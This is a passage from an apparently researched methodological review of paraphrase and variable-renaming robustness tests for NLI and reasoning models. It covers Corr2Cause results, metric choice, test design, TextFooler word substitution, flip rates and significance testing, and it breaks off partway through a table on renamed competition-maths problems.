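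These recall figures are imprecise because they rest on only 33 and 28 valid items. If the 28 descendant items are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 8% to 36%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many items in this version of the dataset restate the same claim and so are not fully independent. Still, the model found about 70% of the valid parent and child hypotheses in the same test, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

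On the renamed test, colliders lowered the model's overall F1 about as much as ancestors and descendants combined. Colliders account for 47 of the 159 extra errors, and the other two relations together account for 42. If the model had kept its original answers on every collider item, its overall F1 would have been 76.6 instead of 67.9. Keeping its original answers on the ancestor and descendant items instead would have given 76.5. The model's F1 on colliders fell by only about 21 points, but colliders make up over a third of the valid items, so they have a large effect on the overall score. Jin and colleagues call ancestors and descendants the main source of the drop, which is true of the F1 scores by relation but not of the overall score.

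The paraphrase test, where this model's drop was larger, has no equivalent breakdown. One would be especially useful there because it could separate results on the loosely paraphrased templates from results on "directly affects", which is hard to misread.

### How much the choice of metric matters

The same 196 errors look much less serious as accuracy. These are the results for RoBERTa-Large MNLI again, on a scale of 0 to 100:

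| Measure | Original | Renamed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid items labelled correctly | 98.5 | 96.8 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy | 98.35 | 91.27 | 7.1 |
| Precision | 92.24 | 77.24 | 15.0 |
| F1 | 94.74 | 67.87 | 26.9 |
| Recall (valid items labelled correctly) | 97.37 | 60.53 | 36.8 |

Accuracy falls only slightly because the model still rejects nearly all the invalid items, which make up most of the test. F1 falls almost four times as far. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) prefer F1 because the labels are so unbalanced, but they still describe the best fine-tuned model as losing much of its "accuracy" under these changes. Renaming lowers its accuracy by only 7 points out of 98.

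Always answering "no" would get 84.77% accuracy. The model beat that by 13.6 points on the original test and by 6.5 points after renaming, so it lost about half of its advantage.

For the sixteen models other than RoBERTa-Large MNLI, Jin and colleagues report only the F1 on each altered set, and very different behaviour can produce the same F1. GPT2-Large, for example, scored 31.99 on the renamed set. A model would score about 32 if it accepted 65 of the 342 valid items and no invalid ones, with an accuracy of 88%. It would also score about 32 if it accepted most of the test set, including 270 valid items and 1,080 invalid ones, with an accuracy of 49%. The F1 scores therefore don't show whether the other sixteen models fail by missing valid inferences, as RoBERTa-Large MNLI does.

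(Anyone reusing the published accuracies should also know that one is wrong. The paper gives 86.51% for BERT-Base MNLI on the original test, but its precision and recall imply about 96.75%.)

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent group appears to have repeated the fine-tuning with several training seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce models that behave differently on unusual inputs. Jin and colleagues report one score per model, without error bars, and don't mention seeds.

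This matters most for comparisons between models, because a difference of five points between two renamed scores could easily disappear in a second run. It matters less for the overall pattern, since all 34 scores fell, most by more than 20 points. But the seventeen models share one training set and two altered test sets, so they are not seventeen independent pieces of evidence about rewording in general. The newest of them, LLaMA2-7B, came out in 2023, and the results don't show how a current model would behave after the same fine-tuning.

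Most later work on Corr2Cause has not retested fine-tuned models on reworded or renamed items. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of alteration, but on models that they prompted and did not fine-tune. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, but on examples of general causal rules instead of Corr2Cause items. The model's F1 on Corr2Cause doubled to about 37, but this does not show whether the original drops would recur.

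The closest thing to a rerun is *Beyond Correlation*, a student report by Golshahi that is too weak to count as a replication. It used a BERT model with 4 million parameters, 5,000 training examples and one seed. Accuracy was 84.6% on the original validation items and 84.5% on the renamed test items. Always answering "invalid" would also score 84.5% on the current test set, where 982 of the 1,162 items are invalid. The model had probably learned to do that, in which case renaming could not have lowered its accuracy.

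Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) provide a more informative comparison in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, written instructions for the PC algorithm and no training on Corr2Cause. Its F1 was 73.01 on the original test, 72.33 on the renamed one and 75.43 on the paraphrased one. So the altered items, including the loose paraphrases, are not much harder in themselves, at least for a model that works through the premise step by step. Qwen scored more than 20 points below the best fine-tuned model on the original test, but it beat all seventeen fine-tuned models on both altered sets.

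The small differences between Qwen's three scores mean little. Sun and colleagues repeated the original test with three random seeds for generating the answers, and F1 ranged from about 75 to 81. They ran each altered set only once. They also used the newer version of the original test set, which has 1,162 items, while the altered sets still had 2,246, so the scores don't cover exactly the same questions.

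## How is a good paraphrase or renaming test designed?

Designing and running a paraphrase or renaming test takes six steps:

1. Find candidate cues, by counting which words, phrases or names predict the label, or by training a classifier on only part of each item.
2. Choose a change that removes one suspected cue. If several change at once, a drop doesn't show which of them mattered.
3. Confirm that the correct label still holds after the change.
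4. Keep the trained model fixed, and don't use the changed items to choose training settings.
5. Score the same items before and after, and save every answer.
6. Report how uncertain the difference is.

The hard part of designing a paraphrase test is confirming that the labels are still correct. If paraphrasing changes the right answer on 10% of items, a perfect classifier will lose 10 points of accuracy when scored against the old labels. The four common paraphrasing methods tend to fail in different ways.

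| Method | Typical failure | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one sentence template for another | One loose template affects hundreds of items | Compare each pair of templates with the formal definition |
| Ask people to rewrite | Writers add or lose a detail | Have someone else label the new item without seeing the old label |
| Ask a language model to rewrite | Near-copies, or drift in meaning | Have people check a random sample |
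| Search for word swaps that fool the classifier | The search finds words that aren't synonyms | Have people label the items that fooled it |

### A hard case for templates

Corr2Cause creates its paraphrases by template substitution, so there are only six pairs of sentences to check, but a mistake in one pair affects every item that uses that template. The collider template alone covers 373 of the 2,246 test items. Its original wording, that there is "at least one collider (i.e., common effect)" of A and B, becomes "A and B together cause some other variable(s)", which may not be equivalent.

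Two sentences are equivalent if each entails the other, so a paraphrase has to be checked in both directions. The original may not entail the paraphrase because of the word "together". In the wet lawn example, rain or the sprinkler is enough by itself, and a reader might reserve "together" for cases like two people lifting a piano that neither could lift alone. A causal graph doesn't show whether two causes need each other, so someone who reads "together" strictly would answer "invalid" to all 121 collider items labeled "valid".

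In the other direction, the difficulty is "cause". Jin and colleagues define a collider of two variables as a child of both, so both must cause it directly. Suppose A and B directly cause C, while C and D directly cause E:

A → C ← B and C → E ← D

No other graph fits the same statistics. A and D both cause E, A only through C, so the paraphrase is true of A and D on an ordinary reading. But they have no child in common, so the correct label is "invalid". The phrase "common effect" in the original can be misread the same way, though the technical term next to it helps.

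So the two templates are equivalent only if "together" means "both" and "cause" means "directly cause". "Some variable is a direct effect of both A and B" would have been a safer paraphrase, and it still avoids the words "collider" and "common effect".

A program can run the same two-way check by using an NLI model to test whether each sentence entails the other. This is risky when the checker may have the faults under study. A checker that relies on word overlap, as BERT tends to, would accept a sentence with its subject and object swapped as a paraphrase of the original.

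### Rewriting by people and by language models

Human writers produce more varied rewordings than a template can. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 reasoning problems and had people validate every one. In some of the problems, a model decides whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a claim. In one, the claim is that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and the new fact is "You are too lazy to get out of bed." The researchers accept "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" as a paraphrase. They reject "You're feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed" because illness is a much better reason to cancel than laziness.

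Their rule requires a paraphrase to keep the label, fit the same situation, and not contradict the rest of the problem. This standard is looser than full equivalence and suits everyday reasoning, but it would be risky in Corr2Cause, where dropping the word "directly" can change the answer.

Language models are a cheaper source of paraphrases. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) used one model to reword science questions and a model from a different family to answer them, so that the answering model would not benefit from its own style. A program rejected any rewording that was empty, identical to the original or much shorter, and allowed up to three retries. These checks did not test whether the meaning was preserved, and manual inspection found rewordings that added or omitted information. If the retries failed, the program kept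 the original question. This makes pairing easy but leaves unchanged items in the "paraphrased" set, which makes the drop in accuracy look smaller.

Paraphrasing also involves a trade-off between variety and accuracy. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, compared several models as paraphrasers. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.7% of the time but tended to produce near-copies, which test very little. Qwen2.5-3B's rewrites were much more varied but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's rewrites were varied and kept the meaning 96.4% of the time, but DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, so its own score is somewhat suspect.

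Using two judge models helps check that rewrites keep the original meaning. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite maths problems and kept the rewrites that a judge model rated as equivalent. A second judge, from another company, accepted only 86% of those.

They also found that text written by language models has a style that other models can learn. They trained models to find the reworded version of a maths problem, on a benchmark whose rewordings came from a language model. Training on problems that another language model had reworded, with an unrelated prompt, raised the score by about 30 points compared with training on edits made by computer algebra. Training on rewordings made by machine-translating the problems into another language and back raised it by less than 2. A classifier trained on model-written text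 might look robust on model-written paraphrases because it has learned the style.

The computer-algebra edits in that study had a stronger check. A program proved each edited problem equivalent to its source, so nobody had to judge whether the meaning had changed. Corr2Cause could come close to this, because a program already computes its labels from graphs. A person would only have to confirm that each new template expresses the intended relation.

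### Word swaps chosen to fool the model

A well-known program for adversarial word substitution is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. (The first author is Di Jin. Zhijing Jin worked on both TextFooler and Corr2Cause.) It needs only the classifier's outputs, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much this lowers the classifier's score for its current label. Rank the words by that effect.
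2. For the most important word, list up to 50 others with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the sentence, and discard it if a separate program rates the new sentence as too different from the old one.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, use the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and move on to the next word.

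On 1,000 SNLI items, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% while changing 18.5% of the words, or one or two words in a typical eight-word text. When it chose the same share of words at random, accuracy was 59.2%, so much of the drop comes from its search for which words to change. Such a test can show whether someone could fool the classifier, but it doesn't measure how the classifier handles ordinary rewording.

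Some of the swaps also change the right answer. In an example from Di Jin and colleagues, the premise is about a running kid and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", which no longer follows if "kid" becomes "girl". In a sample of 100 SNLI items, people's labels for the original and altered versions agreed 85% of the time. Invalid swaps therefore can't explain most of the fall to 4.0%, but they could lower a perfect classifier's score by up to about 15 points.

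The similarity filter was supposed to exclude word changes that alter a sentence's meaning, but it had almost no effect on SNLI. Removing it lowered average sentence similarity from 0.45 to 0.44 and BERT's accuracy from 4.0% to 3.6%. SNLI's sentences are so short that the similarity score barely drops when changing one word alters the meaning.

Few of the candidate words are synonyms, which is also a problem. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 words nearest to a given word in the kind of embedding that TextFooler uses. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and about 1 was a synonym in the wrong sense. This count is strict because it includes only synonyms listed in the dictionary database WordNet, but most of the other candidates were unrelated words.

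The wording of the question put to human judges also matters. Di Jin and colleagues asked whether the original and altered sentences were similar, and the average score on SNLI was 0.86 out of 1. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by one word, even if that word changes the meaning. They instead asked whether the change preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's altered reviews averaged 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". In one film review, TextFooler had changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they tightened the limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgments, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021)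 tended to disagree that the new words kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the context.

Selecting rewordings because they change a model's answer raises the share that also change the right answer. If 5% of rewordings change the right answer, a perfect classifier changes its answer on exactly those 5%, so every "failure" the search finds is an invalid item. Real classifiers also make mistakes, but invalid items are still overrepresented among their failures. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people's judgments stayed the same after a synonym swap for 85% of ordinary examples, but for only 71% of examples that a search had selected because the swap changed the model's answer.

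A test built by searching for rewordings that fool a model is also specific to that model. Two older classifiers got 58.2% and 54.6% right on SNLI items that had all fooled BERT. Comparisons between models are fairer when they use one set of rewordings, fixed before looking at any model's answers.

For a fixed test set, people can label a random sample of the changed items without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. If they find no errors in 100 items, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. Label errors at that rate could explain a 2-point drop in accuracy, but probably not a 20-point drop.

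### Renaming variables

Renaming is easier to get right, because the names in a formal problem are arbitrary. Let σ be a rule that gives each old name a different new name. The renamed item is

*T*(premise, hypothesis) = (σ(premise), σ(hypothesis)).

Consistently renaming the variables in a Corr2Cause problem relabels the nodes of every graph that fits the premise and changes nothing else. The renamed hypothesis holds in all the renamed graphs exactly when the original hypothesis holds in all the original graphs, so the label stays the same and no human needs to check it.

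The renaming rule has to be one-to-one. If A and B both became X, "A is independent of B" would turn into "X is independent of X". The same rule also has to apply to both the premise and the hypothesis, or the hypothesis would mention variables that the premise never introduced.

A correct renaming rule can still be implemented incorrectly. If a program swaps A and B by changing every A to B and then every B to A, "A correlates with B" becomes "B correlates with B" and then "A correlates with A". The usual solution is to replace each name with a unique placeholder before inserting the new names. The Corr2Cause test avoids the problem because its old and new letters don't overlap.

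Names can also collide with ordinary text. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in competition maths problems. Their program rejected any new name that the problem already used, and did not rename constants such as π. In the solutions, they replaced the longest names first so that a short name could not match the beginning of a longer one.

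They still ran into trouble with the variable *a*. In one experiment, they renamed the variables in a model's earlier solution and had the model continue from the opening of the renamed version. The renaming rule changed both the variable *a* and the English article to "coefalpha", so "a randomly chosen point" became "coefalpha randomly chosen point". Matching only whole words doesn't prevent this, because the article is a whole word. The model often repaired the text, which could hide the mistake from anyone looking only at scores.

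The same mistake can happen with Corr2Cause. Its premises begin "Suppose there is a closed system", and one hypothesis template contains "a cause", so a program that ignored case when renaming variable A would also rename these articles. Matching only capital letters fixes this, but it would still rename the article in a paraphrase that begins "A variable…".

Longer names can also make an item too long for the model. Language models process text in tokens, and while a capital letter is usually one token, an invented name may be several. Corr2Cause premises with six variables average about 435 tokens, and BERT accepts at most 512. If each letter became a three-token name, many items would no longer fit, and the program would cut off part of the text. The missing text would then lower performance for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

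### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Renaming variables can lower a model's accuracy for two reasons. The model may have relied on a cue in the old names, such as alphabetical order, or it may not have learned to treat the new names as variables. The Corr2Cause test changes the order and the letters at once, so a drop in accuracy could have either cause.

Two extra versions of the test would separate these explanations:

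| | Alphabetical order kept | Alphabetical order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from training | Original test: A, B, C… | Shuffled: for example C, A, B… |
| New letters | Shifted: U, V, W… | Corr2Cause renaming: Z, Y, X… |

If shuffling the familiar letters causes most of the drop, the model probably relied on particular letters or their order. If most of the drop appears when the letters are new but still in order, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. In a three-variable item, the shuffle should use only A, B and C, because adding F would create a combination the model may never have seen in a system of that size.

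The shuffled version also has a flaw, because a premise that lists its variables as "C, A and B" looks unusual when the original lists are alphabetical. Sorting the list again would fix that but would also change each variable's position, which may itself be a cue. If the letters follow the order of the arrows, as they may in Corr2Cause, the first variable listed is never an effect, and straightforward renaming keeps it first. A thorough test would run the shuffle both with and without re-sorting.

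When names have everyday meanings, a good test can also vary how helpful they are. Hao and colleagues used descriptive names, unrelated words, misleading terms and random strings. In one problem about the volume of a buoy, the misleading name for the volume was "surfacearea". A model that does worse with a misleading name like this than with a random string is probably using the name's meaning.

### Changes that should alter the answer

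A good test also includes small changes that should alter the answer, because a model that ignores its input passes any test that only checks whether its answers stay the same.

Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked experts, often a dataset's own creators, to edit test items slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. They call the results contrast sets. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) gave crowd workers SNLI items with a target label and had them edit either the premise or the hypothesis just enough to make that label correct. Kaushik and colleagues call these counterfactual edits, and used them for training as well as testing.

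In Corr2Cause, the hypothesis "A directly causes C" can be paired with two slightly different premises. It is valid in the three-variable collider example, where A and B are independent, and invalid when the premise is changed so that A and B are independent only once C is held fixed. A model should get credit only if it answers both items correctly. A model that always answers "no" gets half the individual items right but none of the pairs. So does a model that recognises the hypothesis template and ignores the premise, because the hypothesis is identical in both items.

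Combining the two kinds of change is better still. If a model tells the two premises apart both before and after the letters are renamed, its answers are harder to explain by a fixed response or by reliance on the original letters.

### Drop, flip rate and worst case

The drop can hide a lot of instability. Here are made-up results for 100 items with two possible labels:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
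|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the drop is zero. But the model changed its answer on 16 items, which gives a flip rate of 16%. If *b* items go from right to wrong, *c* go from wrong to right, and *n* is the total, then for a task with two labels

drop in accuracy = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n* and flip rate = 100 × (*b* + *c*) / *n*.

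With three labels, an answer can also change from one wrong label to another, which adds to the flip rate but not to *b* or *c*.

Srikanth and colleagues measure the reverse of this, consistency, which is the chance that a model is right on both of two phrasings of a problem or wrong on both. They show how much consistency can vary at a given accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy might get every phrasing right for 80% of problems and every phrasing wrong for the rest, giving a consistency of 100%. If it instead got 80% of the phrasings right for every problem, its consistency would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The 84% in the example above is midway between the two.

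A model that samples its output will sometimes change its answer even when the question doesn't change. Running the original test twice gives a baseline flip rate to subtract from the flip rate on the paraphrased or renamed test. Fine-tuned classifiers normally give the same output for the same input, so the second run is unnecessary for them.

Another measure is the share of originally correct items that the model gets wrong after rewording, which is *b* divided by the number originally correct. Hao and colleagues use it because a model with a low original score has little room to drop. In the example it is 8/80, or 10%. It ignores the 8 items that the model got right only after rewording, so it can be high even when overall accuracy did not fall.

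With several rewordings of each item, one can also report worst-case accuracy, which credits a model only if it answers every version correctly. Yu and colleagues did this for factual questions that a model had first answered correctly. On one dataset, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of questions with a single rewording, and on 26.0% with at least one of five. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 41%, so the failures seem to be concentrated in certain questions. Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as rewordings are added, so a report should state how many were used. More rewordings also make it more likely that an item includes an invalid one. If 2% of rewordings change the right answer, nearly 10% of items will have at least one bad version among five.

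### Is the difference more than chance?

Because the same items appear in both tests, the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test does this for accuracy using only the items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the rewording made no difference on average, each of these items would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The example has an even split, with eight in each direction, so it gives no evidence of a drop in accuracy.

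If 13 of the 16 changes had been for the worse and 3 for the better, accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 70%. The chance of 16 coin tosses splitting at least that unevenly is about 2%. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 100 items would give about 10%, because it would not account for the 84 items on which nothing changed.

RoBERTa-Large MNLI, the best fine-tuned model on Corr2Cause, made 37 errors on the original test and 196 after renaming. These counts are enough to rule out chance in the choice of items as the explanation for the difference. Only the 37 items the model first got wrong could have improved, so between 159 and 233 of the 2,246 answers changed, a flip rate of 7% to 10%. Even if all 37 improved, 196 got worse, and a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance.

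F1 needs a different method because it isn't an average of scores on separate items. A common choice is the paired bootstrap, which draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and keeps each item's two answers together. It then recalculates both F1 scores and the drop between them, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting drops is a confidence interval. In Corr2Cause, it would be better to draw whole premises with all their hypotheses, since a model that processes a premise incorrectly may misclassify several of its hypotheses.

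None of this covers variation between training seeds. To account for it, Habibullah and colleagues trained each of their main models with eight seeds and resampled the seeds along with the test items. Repeating the fine-tuning a few times is usually practical for a classifier as small as BERT.

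## How large are the drops on other inference and reasoning tests?

Rewording ordinary English usually lowers a fine-tuned inference classifier's accuracy by only a few points, whereas rewording Corr2Cause lowered F1 by an average of 26.5 points. The effect of renaming varies more, from a drop of about 3 points on competition maths to about 30 on one set of everyday causal questions, probably because the words replaced in those questions carry information needed to answer them.

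Some of these numbers come from models fine-tuned on the task, and others from off-the-shelf models that were prompted, sometimes with a few worked examples. The studies also report different measures, including drops in accuracy, flip rates and the share of correct answers lost.

### Paraphrases written by people

Srikanth and colleagues collected human-written paraphrases of problems that test two kinds of reasoning. Defeasible inference problems, like the one about cancelling a job interview, ask whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a claim. Abductive inference problems ask which of two explanations better connects two events. In one example, George decides to buy a TV, and it turns out just as he'd hoped. The more likely explanation is that he put the TV where he wanted it, rather than that its screen was cracked.

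Their main measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the chance that two phrasings of a problem are both answered correctly or both answered wrongly. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model answers correctly, then

consistency = average over all problems of [θ² + (1 − θ)²].

If a model gets every phrasing right on seven of ten problems, every phrasing wrong on one, and half the phrasings right on the other two, its accuracy is 80%. The first eight problems each contribute 1 to the consistency average, and the last two each contribute 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so its consistency is 9/10, or 90%.

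The same quantities show how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from wording. The variance within one problem is θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.05 in this example, and the variance over all answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Wording therefore accounts for 31% of the variance, and the rest comes from some problems being harder than others.

Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each task. The last column of this table is calculated from their accuracy and consistency figures.

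| Task and source of the problems | Accuracy on the usual test set | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive, short stories | 83.5% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% |
| Defeasible, photo captions | 86.7% | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| Defeasible, everyday events | 82.6% | 77.9% | 87.1% | 37% |
| Defeasible, social norms | 90.9% | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% |

Accuracy is only 2 to 5 points lower on the paraphrases, although wording accounts for more than a third of the variance. The drop is approximate because the researchers chose many problems on which RoBERTa had little confidence in the right answer, then reweighted the results to match the usual test set.

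DeBERTa, a newer fine-tuned model, appears to drop much further than RoBERTa. It scored 88% to 94% on the usual test sets and 77% to 82% on the paraphrases. But this comparison is less reliable than RoBERTa's, because problems that are hard for RoBERTa are probably hard for DeBERTa too, and reweighting by DeBERTa's confidence may not fully correct for that.

Some of the most consistent models were barely more accurate than guessing. GPT-3 Curie, prompted with 36 examples, was 79% to 91% consistent but only 51% to 53% accurate. A simple word-counting model was 100% consistent on the abductive problems and 52% accurate.

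When Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on more examples, its accuracy rose but its consistency fell. Its consistency had started out perfect because, with 5% of the examples or fewer, the model gave the same answer to every problem. Pretraining on more text raised both accuracy and consistency, with consistency rising fastest before 100 million tokens.

They also tested whether cues in the reworded sentence explain the inconsistency. They trained a second RoBERTa on the new fact without the premise or the claim, and treated a problem as likely to contain a cue if this model got it right. The full model's consistency was 87% to 91% on those problems and 84% to 94% on the rest. So some inconsistency remains even where a classifier can't find an obvious cue in that sentence.

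On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by language models than on those written by people. People changed more of the words and sentence structure, partly because they were shown the whole problem, while the paraphrasing models were given only the sentence to reword. Studies that use machine-written paraphrases may therefore understate how much rewording reduces consistency.

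### Machine-written paraphrases of NLI items

In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword items from RTE, an older NLI dataset with two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, and crowd workers removed those that were ungrammatical or had a different meaning. The researchers then checked the labels of the remaining 1,178 pairs by hand and removed 52 whose correct label might have changed, even though the crowd workers had accepted each sentence as a paraphrase. This left 1,126 pairs, which they called PaRTE.

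They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and prompted GPT-3 without examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Paraphrased accuracy | Drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72.11% | 72.55% | −0.44 | 9.50% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 83.83% | 82.59% | 1.24 | 7.99% |
| GPT-3, prompted | 80.90% | 79.12% | 1.78 | 10.12% |

BERT's negative drop means that it did slightly better on the paraphrases. RoBERTa changed its answer on 90 items, or about one in twelve. Its two accuracy scores imply that 52 of those answers went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. That split could easily arise by chance, so there's no clear evidence that paraphrasing lowered RoBERTa's accuracy.

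After paraphrasing, RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its originally correct answers and 20.9% of its incorrect ones. Both BERT and RoBERTa also changed their answers about 5 percentage points more often when the premise and hypothesis were both reworded than when only one was.

During training, Verma and colleagues saved the version of each model that scored best on a paraphrased development set. This probably made these classifiers look a little more robust. The models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause did not have this advantage.

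Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six classifiers already fine-tuned on MNLI, including RoBERTa and three sizes of DeBERTa. A language model wrote five small rewordings of each hypothesis. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" could become "The sweat had built up on his face".

They kept a rewording only if the classifier under test predicted that the old and new hypotheses entailed each other. A classifier is usually a poor judge of its own test, but if this one then labels the two hypotheses differently for the same premise, its predictions are inconsistent even if the paraphrase is imperfect. Two human annotators also accepted 99% of a sample of 100 pairs. However, Srikanth and colleagues point out that such a strict filter removes more challenging paraphrases.

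Arakelyan and colleagues tested only items that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, and counted an item as a failure if any of five rewordings changed its label. On average, 12.9% of items failed on MNLI and 23.7% failed on datasets that the classifiers had not trained on. These figures aren't drops in accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls them "performance degradations". On MNLI, the average flip rate for a single rewording must be between 2.6%, if only one rewording changed the label of each failed item, and 12.9%, if all five did.

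The failure rate on Adversarial NLI was much higher, at 41% to 49% across its three parts. But the classifiers got only 27% to 53% of its original items right. With three possible labels, many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a small change could easily overturn.

The paper also reports that about half of the changes were to the opposite label, which makes the failures sound more severe than they were. Neutral has no opposite, so the calculation counts any change from neutral as a change to the opposite label. On MNLI, 13.4% of entailed items failed, but only 2.8% ever received the label "contradiction".

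### Rewriting logical rules

A rewording can preserve the answer and still require extra reasoning. Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *RobustLR*, tested such rewordings with short logic puzzles that a program built from templates. One puzzle contains the fact "Charlie is tall" and the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall". The model has to label the statement "Erin is kind" as true, false or unknown.

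One type of change replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", which is logically equivalent, so the right answer is still "true". Another type makes a small edit that changes the answer. For example, if the rule requires Charlie to be both tall and round, knowing that Charlie is tall is no longer enough, and the answer becomes "unknown". These changes don't alter the names, which are ordinary first names.

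Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and several sizes of T5, another pretrained language model, on puzzles of this kind. The models were nearly perfect on new puzzles made the same way as the training data, but inconsistent on the altered ones, especially those with negation. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, did better than the smaller models but worse than people.

This study is the closest parallel to Corr2Cause among the rewording studies, since it also combines templated training text with very high scores on the ordinary test. However, the size of the effect isn't directly comparable, because the researchers calculate F1 over the original and altered versions of each puzzle together instead of subtracting one score from the other. Using a contrapositive also takes an extra logical step, so some failures may come from harder problems rather than reliance on a particular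 wording.

### Names of people and places

If an NLI item mentions real people or places, a model may have already learned whether the hypothesis is true, and this can interfere with the inference. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They prompted the models with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning them on the task. In their main dataset, the premise and hypothesis contain the same two names, and the label depends only on the words connecting those names.

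One test of the effect of memory replaced the connecting words in the premise at random. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas, but a model may have memorized the second statement as true. Each model also judged separately whether each hypothesis was true. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference when they had judged its hypothesis true.

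A second set of changes kept the connecting words and replaced the names. "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y" in one version and a sentence about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples in another. The researchers always replaced a name with another of the same type, because a verb's meaning can depend on its object, as in "running a company" and "running software". These replacements don't change the right label, but the models generalised worse when the new names were more common in news text.

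These names are meaningful, so replacing them removes both a possible distraction and some background knowledge. The resulting errors also arise differently from those of a classifier trained on SNLI. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the bias towards remembered facts to pretraining, and hypothesis-only cues to the labelled dataset used in supervised training.

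The characters' names in a school maths problem shouldn't affect the answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed these names in 341 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In another 336, they changed the format of numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They prompted three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them on the problems, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong after the change.

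| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

Han and colleagues call these percentages flip rates, but they don't count answers that went from wrong to right, so the true flip rates are at least this high. For the same reason, the drop in accuracy can't be calculated from most of the percentages, though Mistral's result on number formats does give a minimum. If 63.1% of all its answers went from right to wrong, at most 36.9% could have gone the other way, so its accuracy fell by at least 26 points.

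That is a very large effect for writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The change may have affected how the model wrote its final answer, though this is speculation. If the scoring program accepted "18" but not "18 dollars", it would count a correct solution as an error. The results for names are easier to believe, because changing a character's name is less likely to affect the format of the answer.

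### Variable names in competition maths

The renamed maths problems in Hao and colleagues' study are the best comparison for Corr2Cause's renaming test, because variable names are arbitrary in both. Hao and colleagues prompted eighteen off-the-shelf models to solve 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and four renamed versions of each. The average drops below are calculated from their published scores.

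| New names | New name for volume in one problem | Average drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | Solved problems missed after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | 0.8 | 3.5 | 30.0% |
| Unrelated words | calendar | 2.7 | 4.3 | 33.6% |
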